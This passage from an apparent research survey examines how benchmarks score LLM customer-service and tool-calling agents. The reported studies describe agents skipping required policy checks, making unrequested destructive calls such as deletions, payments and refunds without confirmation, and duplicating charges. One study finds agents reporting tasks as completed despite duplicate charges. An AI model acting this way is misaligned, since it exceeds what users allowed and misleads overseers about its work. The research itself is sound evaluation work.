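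How much a check helps also depends on how often the agent breaks the rules. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, turned the airline policy into a program that refuses forbidden actions. The program raised one agent's single-attempt success from 39% to 54% but made no difference to a smaller agent that seldom violated the policy. On a different benchmark, the program had to interpret free text and was often wrong, so blocking actions did harm. Im's retail results fit this pattern because there were few forbidden writes to stop and the reviewer lacked important facts.

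### Skipped checks behind a correct final state

An agent can also break the policy and still leave the database exactly as it should be. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) reports this in 8% to 17% of airline episodes with at least one attempted write. The writes were allowed, but the agent had skipped a lookup it needed in order to know that. Im cites the finding slightly differently, as the percentage of state-changing calls that were hidden policy violations.

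A customer gives a reservation number, says they booked this morning and asks to cancel. The agent cancels without looking up the booking date. If the customer is telling the truth, the cancellation is within the 24-hour limit and the final database is correct. Rabinovich and colleagues call this a near miss. If the customer is lying, the same behavior produces a forbidden write.

Their method starts from code that checks each airline rule before a write. For every write in a finished episode, they rerun this code and note which lookups it needs. A second program then searches earlier in the episode for those lookups, or for others that return the same information. If it finds none and the final database is correct, the episode counts as a near miss.

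Six models attempted the 50 airline tasks four times each, using a corrected version of the benchmark. Near misses made up 8.4% to 17.3% of the episodes with a database write, or 4.0% to 8.5% of all episodes. GPT-5 had the highest rate. The agents skipped checks most often when changing flights, usually failing to check whether the new flight was available. Some also relied on the payment method in the original reservation without checking that it was still in the customer's profile.

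These rates depend heavily on the program that searches for earlier lookups. One author labeled about 400 episodes by hand, and the version written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched those labels perfectly, finding near misses in 7% of the episodes. A version written by GPT-5.1-Codex gave a rate of 17% to 20% because it often missed lookups the agent had made. Rabinovich and colleagues also added the flight-status tool, the one agents skipped most often, to the original benchmark so that every required check would be possible, although a flight search could provide the same information.

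Later studies count individual writes, which gives higher figures. In tasks that need a write, Kang and colleagues found a skipped lookup before 33.8% of GPT-5.4's completed writes, 18.5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 14.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. With PolicyGuard, Claude's rate fell to 4.2%. *PolicyGuide* (2026), which covers only successful episodes, reports that 25.4% of an ordinary agent's writes in airline and 47.6% in retail lacked a required lookup. Im, however, found hardly any forbidden writes in retail.

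Palumbo and colleagues found other violations in retail that the score doesn't detect. Without FORGE, the agents looked up products before authenticating the customer in 17 of 1,368 episodes, and 13 of these received full marks. In another 3 episodes, the agent changed an order's address after modifying its items, although the policy forbids any further change by then. All 3 received full marks because the two changes produce the same database in either order.

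The harm near misses would cause depends on how often customers make false claims. Kang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on the 24 refusal tasks with customers who falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved the request or that the agent had already verified their identity. Without PolicyGuard, pass^4 stayed at 75% with the claim about approval and fell to 71% with the claim about identity. These lies had little effect, but neither was about a fact such as the booking date, which an agent may accept without checking.

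## Unrequested changes that a final-state check does not count

An agent can also make a change that nobody asked for and then reverse it, so that the final state looks correct. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of how well language models call tools, does not count these reversed changes. In *CAREFUL-BENCH*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) re-scored the leaderboard's multi-turn part to measure how often they happen.

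### How a turn passes in BFCL

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that ranges from single calls to long tasks with several steps. In the multi-turn part, the agent works with eight simulated services for stock trading, travel, driving, files, support tickets, private messages, social media and arithmetic. Together they offer 128 functions (BFCL's word for tools). Each of the 200 conversations has four versions. The base version and a version with a much longer context give the agent everything it needs. Of the other two, one lacks a function for one turn and the other lacks a value for one turn.

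The user is a fixed list of messages, and each message has its own reference calls. BFCL runs the agent's calls on one copy of the services and the reference calls on another. It compares the copies after every turn, whereas τ-bench compares databases only at the end of an episode. A turn passes if it meets two conditions:

- The public state of every service is the same in both copies.
- Every result that the reference calls returned in that turn also appears among the results the agent has received so far, in any order.

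A turn fails automatically if the reference makes a call and the agent makes none, and one failed turn fails the conversation. The second condition makes BFCL stricter than τ-bench about skipped lookups, because an agent that never reads a stock price lacks the result that the reference obtained. But extra calls don't cause a failure if the two copies still match.

Suppose the user asks the agent to replace the contents of `notes.txt` with a new line of text. The reference solution uses one call to `echo`. An agent that deletes the file with `rm` and then recreates it with `echo` ends up with the same file, so it passes. On a real computer, the file would be gone if the `echo` call failed.

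Kovalenko and Redchych give posting a tweet twice as another mistake that a final-state check does not count. That seems right only if the agent also removes the duplicate, since a second tweet would change the public state. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* describes a similar case in which the model xLAM-2-8b places the same stock order twice and corrupts the state.

### Sorting 128 functions by what they change

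The agent can't tell from BFCL's function descriptions whether a call deletes, sends or pays. Kovalenko and Redchych therefore ran each function in BFCL's own simulators and compared the state before and after. They classed a function as a write if at least one successful call changed the state, and otherwise as a read. The calls came from the 800 reference solutions, 4,388 recorded conversations of six models, and automatic trial calls from many starting states. They found 79 reads and 49 writes.

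They also ran each write a second time, on the state the first call had produced. If the second call changes nothing, the write is idempotent, and repeating it by accident does no further harm. Deleting a file is idempotent because the second attempt fails. Copying a file and 15 other writes are not idempotent.

The method can only detect consequences that the simulators include. For example, `place_order` doesn't take money out of the trading account, and `contact_customer_support` changes nothing.

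Classifying a write as destructive takes judgment. The paper defines a destructive write as one that reaches another person or can't be undone. This covers deleting or overwriting data, sending messages, moving money and acting in the physical world. The two authors and two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, labeled all 128 functions without seeing each other's answers.

All four agreed on 38 of the 49 writes. Some agreement arises by chance, so researchers usually report kappa, which corrects for it:

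$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

The two humans agreed on 43 of the 49 writes, or 88%. Given how many functions each of them marked, they would have agreed on about 53% by chance, so their kappa is 0.74. Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two annotators, is 0.75 for all four. People often call values in this range substantial agreement, but the disputed functions include some that agents use a lot.

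The humans disagreed with the models in three cases. The models counted overwriting a file and filing a support ticket as destructive, and the humans didn't. The humans counted removing an empty directory, and the models didn't. A function counts as destructive if any one annotator said so. Kovalenko and Redchych did not want a majority vote because the two models, which come from the same company and agreed on 48 of the 49 writes, could have settled every tie.

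The final list has 24 functions, seven more than an earlier list made by majority vote of three annotators. Some entries are debatable. The list includes `create_ticket`, although a customer-service agent does little damage by filing a ticket for a colleague. It also includes `mv`, which moves a file, because one human marked it. Elsewhere, the paper says that an earlier hand label of `mv` as destructive was an error.

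### Passing conversations with unrequested destructive calls

The reference solutions in the base category contain 1,142 calls, of which 532 are reads (47%), 268 are ordinary writes (23%) and 342 are destructive writes (30%). Writes make up more than half of the calls, compared with 14% to 18% of the steps in the τ-bench episodes from *SABER*. One likely reason is that BFCL's user states the necessary values in the request, so the agent has less to look up.

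Kovalenko and Redchych replayed recorded conversations call by call and compared them with the reference solutions. They count a call to a destructive function as unrequested if the reference doesn't use that function in that turn, or uses it fewer times. Under their stricter score, a conversation passes only if it passes BFCL and contains no unrequested destructive calls or repeated non-idempotent writes. All the reference solutions meet this standard.

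The table shows six of the 13 models. The last three columns count calls beyond the reference in the 200 base conversations.

| Model | Base: BFCL → stricter score (%) | All four categories: BFCL → stricter score (%) | Extra destructive writes | Extra ordinary writes | Extra reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 77.0 → 62.5 | 70.1 → 53.6 | 48 | 90 | 67 |
| xLAM-2-3B | 72.5 → 68.5 | 58.1 → 48.4 | 17 | 81 | 104 |
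| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5 → 69.0 | 64.9 → 59.1 | 17 | 67 | 459 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.0 → 54.5 | 49.1 → 43.9 | 24 | 73 | 423 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0 → 46.5 | 41.4 → 36.1 | 30 | 96 | 224 |
| Hammer2.1-7B | 24.0 → 23.0 | 21.2 → 19.2 | 77 | 138 | 314 |

The leader, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, loses 14.5 points in the base category, or 29 of the 154 conversations it had passed. It loses all 29 because of unrequested destructive calls, since it made no duplicate writes there. Hammer made more such calls but loses only one point, because most of them were in conversations it failed anyway.

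Among the 11 open models, the ranking barely changes, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between BFCL's score and the stricter one. The stricter score can only turn passes into failures, and the open models' base scores run from 0% to 77%, so most of them are too far apart to change places. At the top of the ranking, however, the small xLAM model overtakes the large one in the base category. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which isn't in the correlation, trails Llama-xLAM-2-8B in every category on BFCL's score but leads it in every category on the stricter one.

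Extra reads were often more common than extra writes. For every 100 reference calls of the same kind, Sonnet made 86 extra reads, 25 extra ordinary writes and 5 extra destructive writes, but Llama-xLAM-2-8B made 13 extra reads, 34 extra ordinary writes and 14 extra destructive writes. An extra read is rarely a mistake, but it adds computation because the model has to process the whole conversation again at every step. Steps that the task didn't need took up 0% to 28% of the input tokens in the base category, depending on the model.

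Not all unrequested calls did harm. The rule also counts calls that the simulator rejects, so some may have changed nothing. Others may be reasonable workarounds. Llama-xLAM-2-8B made 104 unrequested destructive calls in the missing-function category, about twice as many as in the base category. Liu and Han (2026) point out in *Asking Earns Nothing* that when the function for moving a file is missing, an agent can copy the file and delete the original. The user gets what they wanted, but the deletion counts as unrequested.

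Changing which functions are classed as destructive affects the counts much more than the ranking. Haiku made 70 unrequested destructive calls across all four categories by one annotator's list and 201 by the final list. The difference comes mainly from `echo` and `mv`. The leader loses between 14.0 and 14.5 points in the base category with every list.

These results mostly describe open models with at most 8 billion parameters. Kovalenko and Redchych's $100 budget for commercial models covered the tests on Haiku but only some of those on Sonnet. The services also have little in common with a shop's returns desk, so the rates may not apply to customer service.

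### Telling the model which tools are destructive

If agents make these calls because they don't know what a function does, labels might help. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, has labels that mark a tool as read-only, destructive or idempotent. Kovalenko and Redchych added these labels to BFCL's function descriptions and reran eight models without instructing them to use the labels.

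Nothing changed measurably. The largest change in BFCL score was a 1.9-point gain for Hammer, which could easily be chance. The number of unrequested destructive calls fell slightly for three models and rose for the other five, including from 256 to 301 for Qwen3-8B. An explicit instruction to be careful with tools labeled destructive might work better, but the paper doesn't test one.

Training with such labels has had little effect so far. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on simulated office work that required it to ask before deleting or sending anything, then tested it on 547 online-shopping tasks with tools it had never seen. The original model paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation 7 times. The trained model solved 83% of the tasks, up from 74%, but acted without confirmation 24 times. When effect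 labels were added to the training data and the tools were renamed, it did so 19 times, which was not a significant improvement.

Another version learned to decline requests that none of its tools could handle. It had the highest BFCL average of all the versions, 70.0% compared with the original model's 68.7%, so a developer who looked only at BFCL would have chosen it. But it asked customers least often, and made 64 payments, cancellations and refunds in the shop without confirmation.

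### Why asking first can cost points

In the base category, 322 of the 734 reference turns include a destructive call, and none of those calls follows a confirmation. If an agent stops to ask "Shall I delete this file?", the scripted user doesn't answer, so the turn ends without a call and the conversation fails.

BFCL's two categories with missing information are meant to test whether the agent asks for it, but they don't reward asking either. The reference for the incomplete turn is empty, and BFCL skips that turn. According to Liu and Han, the developers added a check for it on 31 October 2024 and removed it eight days later. The developers said they would instead test whether the model performs correctly once it has the missing information.

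In one such conversation, the user asks for 100 shares at $150 without naming the company, and the next scripted message names Apple. GPT-5.4 asks which stock the user means, places the order on the next turn and passes. If it had asked once more before buying, it would have failed. Qwen3.6-27B guesses Apple and buys at once, and it fails only because it has nothing left to do on the next turn and makes no call. A wrong guess can pass, as in another run where GPT-5.4 tries to buy a stock with the invented symbol "PROM", the simulator rejects the order, and the rest of the conversation goes well.

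Liu and Han measured how well agents decide whether to act by pairing incomplete turns with the same turns from the base conversations, where nothing is missing. The agent should act on the complete turn and hold back on the incomplete one. Lookups don't count as acting, and an agent that always acts or never acts scores 50%. GPT-5.4 scored highest of seven models, with 80.7% over 223 pairs, although BFCL's own score ranked it sixth on the same incomplete conversations.

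They then told GPT-5.4 to act immediately, without asking or refusing. Its BFCL score rose by 13.5 and 16.0 points in the two categories with missing information, and by 23.5 points on the matching base conversations. It was about as good as before at deciding when to act, because it acted more often on both complete and incomplete turns. On incomplete turns with a missing value, it attempted a write 22.8% of the time, up from 11.4%.

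Asking fewer questions explains only part of the gain. In about 55% of the conversations that newly passed, GPT-5.4 had previously asked a question, received the information and then stopped making calls on a later turn. The new instruction also told GPT-5.4 to carry on. Still, a developer could raise the score this way without improving the agent's judgment.

### A scripted user who answers

Kovalenko and Redchych changed the script so that the user can answer up to two questions per turn. If the agent proposes a destructive action, the user agrees if the reference includes it, and otherwise says no and repeats the request. If the agent asks a clarifying question, the user only repeats the request. The user compares functions but not arguments, so it agrees to delete the wrong file if the reference deletes any file in that turn.

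Two runs of the same open model can differ in up to 147 of the 800 conversations, so the paper compares results conversation by conversation. Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 4.4 points on average and reached 53.5%. It passed 84 conversations it had failed before and failed 49 it had passed, a difference too large to attribute to chance (p = 0.003). Most of the gain came from the 101 conversations in which the user answered a question. Haiku passed 29 of these, up from 11 under the old script.

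The other models gained little or nothing. The xLAM models and Hammer hardly ever asked. Qwen3-8B received 122 answers but did no better overall, partly because it often failed to act on them. The user said yes 38 times, and in 15 of those cases the model made no call.

Even Haiku rarely asked for permission before making destructive calls. The user had said yes before only 53 of its 1,402 destructive calls (3.8%). Of the 712 conversations that need a destructive call, Haiku completed 6 in which the user confirmed every such call. The extra points therefore came mainly from clarifying questions.

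This doesn't mean the models would be careless in customer service. BFCL has no policy that requires confirmation, and its users have usually just asked plainly for the deletion or the message, so asking them to confirm would often be pointless. In τ²-bench, where the policy requires consent before every write, *Calibration is the Bottleneck* reports that GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro obtained it for 97% to 100% of their writes. Qwen3-14B obtained it for only 29% of its airline writes and 34% of its retail writes, so weaker models may need more than a rule in the policy.

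### Duplicate writes after a timeout

Most models made no duplicate writes in BFCL's base category, although Falcon3-7B made 71. Duplicates are a bigger problem when the connection fails and the agent doesn't know whether its request went through. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tests this with six simulated services, including billing, email and support tickets. It counts every write that took effect, even if the agent later reversed it, because a customer who is charged twice has still paid double until the refund arrives.

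After a timeout, an agent can look up whether the charge exists before trying again. This works if the charge went through and only the reply got lost. In that case, leading models told to do everything exactly once made a duplicate in 0.5% of episodes. When the first request was still on its way, the lookup found nothing, and in 56% of episodes the agent tried again and both requests took effect. When the network delivered the same request twice, there were duplicates in 74% of episodes.

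Li proves that lookups alone can't solve the problem unless the agent knows how long a request can remain in transit. Suppose an agent always finishes the job within ten minutes when its first request is lost. To do so, it must send a second request within those ten minutes. If the first request is merely delayed and arrives after eleven minutes, every lookup before then returns the same result as if the request had been lost. The agent therefore sends the second request, and the customer pays twice.

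The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique code that the agent sends with both attempts so that the service carries out only one of them. When every write accepted a key, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% of episodes. Without a key, a company may not learn of the mistake from the agent, which reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate.

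## How argument values are scored

An idempotency key prevents duplicate charges but not charges to the wrong card. To count such mistakes, a benchmark needs a rule for deciding whether an argument value is right. The rules in use give different results even for a call as simple as Mei Davis's return.

Her return has only one item, so suppose for this comparison that she sends back the pet bed as well as the water bottle. The correct call then has these arguments:

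- `order_id`: "#W2890441"
- `item_ids`: "2366567022" and "2751999929"
- `payment_method_id`: "credit_card_1061405"

An agent might enter exactly this call, list the items in the opposite order, choose another of Mei's payment methods, or enter the item numbers as numbers. The last is a data type error because the shop stores item numbers as text. Entering text where a tool expects a number would be the same kind of error. Reordering the items makes no difference to Mei, but the wrong payment method sends her money to the wrong place.

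### Comparing the call with a reference

The simplest rule is equality with the reference call. If $f$ is the tool the agent called, $v_i$ are the values it entered, and a star marks the reference, then

$$\text{match} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f = f^* \text{ and } v_i = v_i^* \text{ for every compared argument } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

τ²-bench's optional check for particular calls belongs to this family. If such a check compares all three arguments of Mei's return, it accepts only the exact call. It rejects the reordered items because a program treats two lists in different orders as unequal, and it rejects the numbers because 2366567022 and "2366567022" are different values to a computer. Final-state scoring can be more lenient about the order: if the tool sorts the items before saving them, the database looks the same either way.

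Requiring equal argument values can also be too strict for lookups, since an agent can often find the same record in several ways. This is one reason some episodes in *Calibration is the Bottleneck* passed τ²-bench but failed a strict comparison of calls.

*ToolTalk* (2023), an earlier benchmark for tool use in conversation, avoids this problem by scoring the two kinds of call differently. For tools that carry out an action, it checks the arguments with a comparison function written for each tool. For other tools, which mostly search a database, it ignores the arguments and compares what the calls return. An agent that misspells Mei's last name gets full credit if the search still finds the same account.

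ToolTalk requires the agent's value for an optional argument to match the reference only if the reference includes one. Otherwise, the agent can enter anything or nothing. This prevents harmless additions from counting as errors, but it can also hide real errors. For instance, if the reference for a calendar entry has no location, an agent could invent one and still pass.

With rules like these, agents could score better on lookups than on actions simply because more ways of filling in a lookup count as correct.

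### Looking for the value in the request

A benchmark can also check an argument without a reference call, by looking for the value in what the user wrote. Garimella, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *RGFC*, do this after checking that the tool exists and that the call has the right parameters. Their measure, Argument Value Exact Match (AVEM), is

$$\text{AVEM} = \frac{\text{number of values found in the request}}{\text{number of arguments the model entered}}$$

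A text value counts as found if it appears in the request as whole words, regardless of capitalization. A number has to equal a number in the request, and every element of a list has to appear there.

A slightly different test determines whether a call passes. A call fails if it has a text value that doesn't occur in the request, but a wrong number fails it only if the request contains a number to compare it with. In one of the benchmark's examples, a user asks for a random password without specifying a length, and the reference call enters a length of 12. AVEM is 0 because the request doesn't contain a 12, but the call passes, as would one with a length of 3, because the request contains no numbers.

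For Mei Davis, everything she writes during the conversation counts as the request. The agent looks her up with `find_user_id_by_name_zip`, entering her first name, last name and zip code. She has stated all three, so AVEM is 3/3 and the lookup passes.

The correct return scores 0/3. Mei has mentioned a water bottle and a pet bed, but the order number, item numbers and payment method ID all come from earlier lookups. The rule therefore rejects the correct item numbers just as it would reject a wrong one, such as the number of her office chair. The pass test as printed covers text and numbers but not lists, so the item list alone might not fail the call, but either the order number or the payment method ID would, because both are text.

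Applied to whole customer-service conversations, this rule would make agents seem far worse at writes than at lookups even if they never made a mistake. It would also reject many correct lookups. For example, after finding Mei's account, the agent calls `get_user_details` with the ID "mei_davis_8935", which she never mentioned.

This problem doesn't arise in the original use of the rule, because Garimella and colleagues test only requests that need at most one call, so no value could come from an earlier lookup. They also point out that the rule checks wording rather than meaning, so it can reject a valid paraphrase.

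The check could search the results of earlier lookups as well as the request. It would then accept Mei's two items, but also her office chair, whose number is in the same order. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes a stricter benchmark, SafeActBench, which requires that the information behind an action concern the right record in its relevant state and that later calls carry forward earlier results correctly. For Mei's return, such a check would have to connect the words "water bottle" with the bottle's entry in her order.

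### Letting a language model decide

Some benchmarks use a language model to decide whether two different values mean the same thing. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) combines this with a check for whether the values are equal. In its simulated shop, an agent helps a customer fill a cart. The model that plays the customer also predicts which tool calls the agent should make in response to each message.

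An agent's call matches a predicted one if it has the same tool and exactly the same arguments. If only the tool is the same, a judge model decides whether the difference matters. The judge also decides whether calls without a counterpart were justified. The score for a turn is

$$s_{\text{turn}} = \frac{\text{matched calls}}{\text{expected calls} + \text{penalty for unjustified extra calls}}$$

The penalty depends on what the extra call does:

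| Extra call | Free per turn | Cost of each further call |
|---|---|---|
| View the cart, product details or availability | 3 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, … |
| Apply a coupon | 2 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, … |
| Search the catalog or get recommendations | 1 | 0.5, 0.75, 1.0, … |
| Add to or remove from the cart | 0 | 1.0 each |

The benchmark penalizes seven needless lookups of product details as much as one needless addition to the cart. It penalizes catalog searches more heavily, and the penalty for three needless searches is 1.25, which is higher than the penalty for one needless addition.

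Suppose the agent should search once and add one product. If it searches correctly but adds the wrong product, the rejected addition presumably counts as an extra call, and the score is 1/(2 + 1), or 0.33. If it adds nothing, the score is 1/2, or 0.5. A wrong write therefore scores lower than a missing one, whereas τ-bench gives zero for either. The weights reflect the designers' view of how much harm each call does, so a lower score for extra writes isn't evidence that writes go wrong more often.

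The expected calls can be wrong too, because the simulator predicts them during the conversation. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde acknowledge that a prediction error can change the score even if the agent's behavior stays the same. They had GPT-5.4 rescore 300 conversations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had judged, and the tool-call scores differed by only 0.03 on average. But both judges compared the agent's calls with the same predictions, so their agreement doesn't show that the predictions were right.

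*PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having people verify the reference calls in advance. The benchmark has 3,000 requests in Chinese, 500 of which shouldn't lead to a call. A judge model, GPT-5.2, decides whether the agent's arguments mean the same as those in the reference. It accepts aliases, different formats, equivalent numbers or data types, and lists that express the same constraint. It is strict about time, so a range of several days doesn't match a single date.

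To test the judge, three people reviewed 100 cases it had marked as parameter errors and confirmed 93, 92 and 88 of them, respectively. All three agreed with the judge on all 100 calls it had marked as missed or unnecessary, so argument values seem harder to judge than the choice of tool.

Applied to Mei's return, the rules give these results:

| Version of the call | Equality on all arguments | Support in the request (Garimella and colleagues) | Equality, then a judge (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde) | Judged equivalence (Xu and colleagues) |
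|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Right | Fails, 0/3 | Right | Right |
| Items in the opposite order | Wrong | Fails, 0/3 | Judge decides, probably right | Probably right |
| Another payment method | Wrong | Fails, 0/3 | Judge decides, probably wrong | Probably wrong |
| Item numbers not stored as text | Wrong | Fails, 0/3 | Judge decides, could go either way | Probably right |

The "probably" entries are inferences from the published rules. Of the rules in the first two columns, equality is too strict because it rejects a harmless change of order, and the request-based rule is too lenient because it can't distinguish the correct call from a refund to the wrong card.

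Data type is the hardest case to score because its effect depends on the tool. The shop's return tool would probably find no item stored as that number and report an error, so the agent could try again. But in the auto-reply task from Liu and colleagues, the tool accepted the text "False", so a judge that accepts equivalent types could pass a call that didn't do what the user wanted.

### Which calls count

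Two benchmarks with the same rule can still report different accuracies if they count different calls. *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (2026), a study of speech-recognition errors in voice agents, separates two measures. If $C$ is the number of calls with the right tool and the right arguments, and $T$ is the number with the right tool whatever the arguments, then conditional argument exact match is

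$$\frac{C}{T}$$

$C/T$ measures how well the model fills in argument values after choosing the right tool. The study's joint accuracy instead divides correct decisions by all examples, including those where the model should make no call. An agent that picks the wrong tool for every difficult request could therefore have a high $C/T$ and a low joint accuracy.

In *PluginEval*, the ranking of models by parameter errors depends on which requests are counted. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate of the five models, with parameter errors in 17.1% of the requests that needed a tool. But it missed a required tool in another 33.7% of those requests, and these could not also count as parameter errors because the benchmark assigns each failed request only one type of error. Among the requests where GPT-5.4 found every required tool, 25.8% had a parameter error, the second-highest rate of the five. Claude Opus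 4.6's rate rises from 18.5% to 21.4% by the same calculation.

In *PluginEval*, mistakes about time were the most common type of parameter error for every model, ahead of missing arguments and other wrong values. They affected 8% to 10% of the requests that needed a tool. The benchmark applies a strict rule to dates but is more lenient about other differences, which may account for some of these errors.

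*Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) divides the argument score further. Its judge marks completeness, parameter name, value, type, format and relevance separately, then averages the marks. A wrong value also lowers the marks for type, format and relevance. If all four fall to zero and the other two are 1, the argument score is 2/6, or 0.33.

That score is then averaged with the scores for using a tool at all, choosing the right one and calling tools in the right order. The judge leaves out the order score if there is only one call, so a single-call refund to the wrong card could score (1 + 1 + 0.33)/3, or 0.78, overall. The breakdown is useful for diagnosis, but a high average can hide an error that τ-bench would fail.

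Two judges from different companies agreed that wrong values were the most common argument fault in this study, four to five times as common as the next. A missing or misnamed parameter also scores zero for its value, so some of the faults counted as wrong values may be one of these instead. The study grades test scenarios, not agents at work. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote the scenarios from tool descriptions, including the calls a future agent should make.

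### When the judge can't see the source

A judge without a reference has to work out from the conversation whether a value is right. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Judges Follow the Reference* that judges often reject correct values they can't see written down.

In one example, an agent searches for rental cars and correctly enters vehicle ID 657356933 in its next call. The search result is 8,560 characters long, but judges receive only the first 1,000, and the ID first appears at character 2,946. All four judges shown in the example reject the ID. The reviewer in Im's experiment had a similar problem when its digest left out an order's status.

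Ma and colleagues sort values by how they reach the call. The agent may copy a value from text the judge can see, copy it from text missing from the judge's input, change its format, use a default from the tool's description, or infer a value that doesn't appear anywhere. They then measure how much less often the judge accepts correct values of each kind $p$ than correct values in plain view:

$$\text{Gap}(p) = A(\text{visible}) - A(p)$$

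Here $A$ is the percentage of correct values that the judge accepts. Some judges give higher scores overall than others, so the study sets each judge's threshold to accept 80% of all correct values.

The study tests seven judges, including Jev, the model from Wu and Lim's experiment. On a benchmark with long tool results, the gap for values missing from the judge's input was 56 to 81 points. Part of this gap is expected, because a careful judge should be less certain of a value that isn't in its input. But on another benchmark, the gap for correct default values was 14 to 51 points, even though nothing had been cut and the tool's description gave the default.

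A controlled test used 257 cases in which the correct value was one of eight entries in an earlier tool result. In one version, the judge could see the correct entry. In the other, the tool result was cut off before the correct entry, but a wrong entry was still visible. Ma and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the judges told correct values from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability, expressed here as a percentage, that a judge scores a random correct value above a random wrong one, so 50 is no better than guessing.

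The four judges in this test scored between 92 and nearly 100 when they could see the correct entry, and between 40 and 49 when it was hidden. When the hidden correct entry was compared only with the visible wrong one, they scored between 27 and 40, so they usually chose the wrong value.

When three of the judges received the full history, they recovered to between 98 and nearly 100 on the controlled test. But on the benchmark with long tool results, the full history didn't help any of the three with values that matched no text, such as the number of bags a passenger must pay for, which an airline agent has to work out.

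Ma and colleagues propose DeRef, a method in which a separate model reads the full history without seeing the agent's value and writes down what the value should be, with its source. In the controlled test with the source hidden, this raised the judges' scores to between 98 and nearly 100. DeRef also improved the scores of every judge tested on three benchmarks.

However, judges can also follow a wrong reference. Ma and colleagues took 59 wrong values that appeared somewhere in the full history and added the surrounding text to the judge's input. Three of the four judges then each accepted between 28 and 49 of them, while the largest, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted only 2. This is a risk for any benchmark whose reference calls come from a model's prediction.

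In customer service, the effect could make writes look worse than they are. If the judge is given a shortened transcript, it can still check a lookup that uses the customer's name, but it may reject a correct refund because the order record has been cut.

### Where the right values come from

Write arguments may also be harder to fill in, whatever the scoring rule, because they often combine identifiers from several records with a condition in the policy, while lookups often take values the customer has stated. The parameters of some τ-bench tools partly support this. The table is inferred from those parameters and doesn't measure how often agents get them wrong.

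| Tool | Kind | Values to enter | Usual source |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find_user_id_by_name_zip` | Read | First name, last name, zip code | Customer |
| `get_order_details` | Read | Order number | Customer or profile |
| `get_product_details` | Read | Product number | Order |
| `search_direct_flight` | Read | Two airports and a date | Customer, or an existing reservation |
| `return_delivered_order_items` | Write | Order number, item numbers, payment method | Order and profile, customer's choice, refund rule |
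| `exchange_delivered_order_items` | Write | The same, plus new item numbers | The same, plus a comparison of products |
| `modify_user_address` | Write | User ID and new address | Profile for the ID, customer for the address |
| `cancel_reservation` | Write | Reservation number | Customer or profile |

Returns and exchanges fit the idea best. For Mei's return, the agent has to find the right order, match "water bottle" to an item number and choose a payment method that she accepts and the policy allows. For an exchange, it also has to compare the available versions of a product, which GPT-4o got wrong with the lamp.

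Address changes and cancellations fit less well. The customer usually states the new address, so the agent mostly has to copy it. A cancellation needs only a reservation number, so no rule for scoring argument values can detect a forbidden cancellation if the number is right.

Many lookups also depend on earlier lookups. EvalScope's *tau2 bench*, a page from a model-testing toolkit, shows an airline task in which Raj Sanchez wants to cancel a trip. He knows his user ID but describes the trip only as the one from Philadelphia to LaGuardia. The agent can use the ID to look up his records, but it has to find the reservation number there before it can read or cancel the reservation.

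An office task from Liu and colleagues requires a similar chain of lookups before a write. The user asks the agent to set an out-of-office message on the email account of the head of the design department. The request includes the message, but the agent has to look up the department, its head and that person's email accounts before it can change the right one.

Calls with more arguments are also more likely to contain an error. Suppose an agent gets each value right 97% of the time, with independent errors. A lookup with one argument is then correct 97% of the time, but an exchange with four is correct only 0.97⁴, or about 89%, of the time. The agent would fail more often on writes even though no single value was harder to enter. A per-call measure would show this difference, which a per-value measure such as AVEM would miss.

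There is some indirect evidence for both explanations. Across 222 tools in *Agent Seer*, those with more parameters tended to have lower tool-calling scores, although the correlation was weak (−0.29). In all 124 combinations of model and setup that Liu and colleagues tested on office work, agents did best on tasks with a single direct request and worse on tasks where a call needs the result of an earlier one. The dependent tasks are also longer, with a median of three calls in the reference solution instead of one, so the dependence between calls may not be the cause.

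Some lookups also have arguments that are hard to fill in. In Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde's simulated shop, an agent searches a catalog of 10,000 products in its own words. Depending on the model, between 29% and 43% of searches for products the customer had already asked about failed to find any of them. Many different search texts can be correct, so the benchmark scores a search by its results, as ToolTalk does. Most of τ-bench's shop and airline lookups are easier to fill in because they take a name, a number or a date.

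None of these studies reports argument accuracy separately for read and write tools, and no other published study seems to. A fair comparison must apply the same scoring rule to both kinds of call and separate values the customer stated from values the agent had to look up or work out. Otherwise, a difference in accuracy between reads and writes could come from the scoring rule or the source of the values.

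## What happens when the agent is given the correct tool

Scoring argument values, even perfectly, covers only one way a tool call can go wrong. An agent may also pick the wrong tool, call the right one too early, or make no call at all. To find out how much the choice of tool matters, researchers can use oracle tool selection, where they tell the agent the correct tool at each step and leave the rest to the agent.

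Let $S$ be the agent's ordinary score and $S_{\text{oracle}}$ its score with the correct tool, both between 0 and 1. The gain estimates what wrong tool choices cost, and the share of the missing score that the agent recovers is

$$\frac{S_{\text{oracle}} - S}{1 - S}$$

If an agent's score rises from 0.6 to 0.7 when it is given the correct tool, it has recovered a quarter of the missing 0.4. The other three quarters must have another cause, such as wrong arguments.

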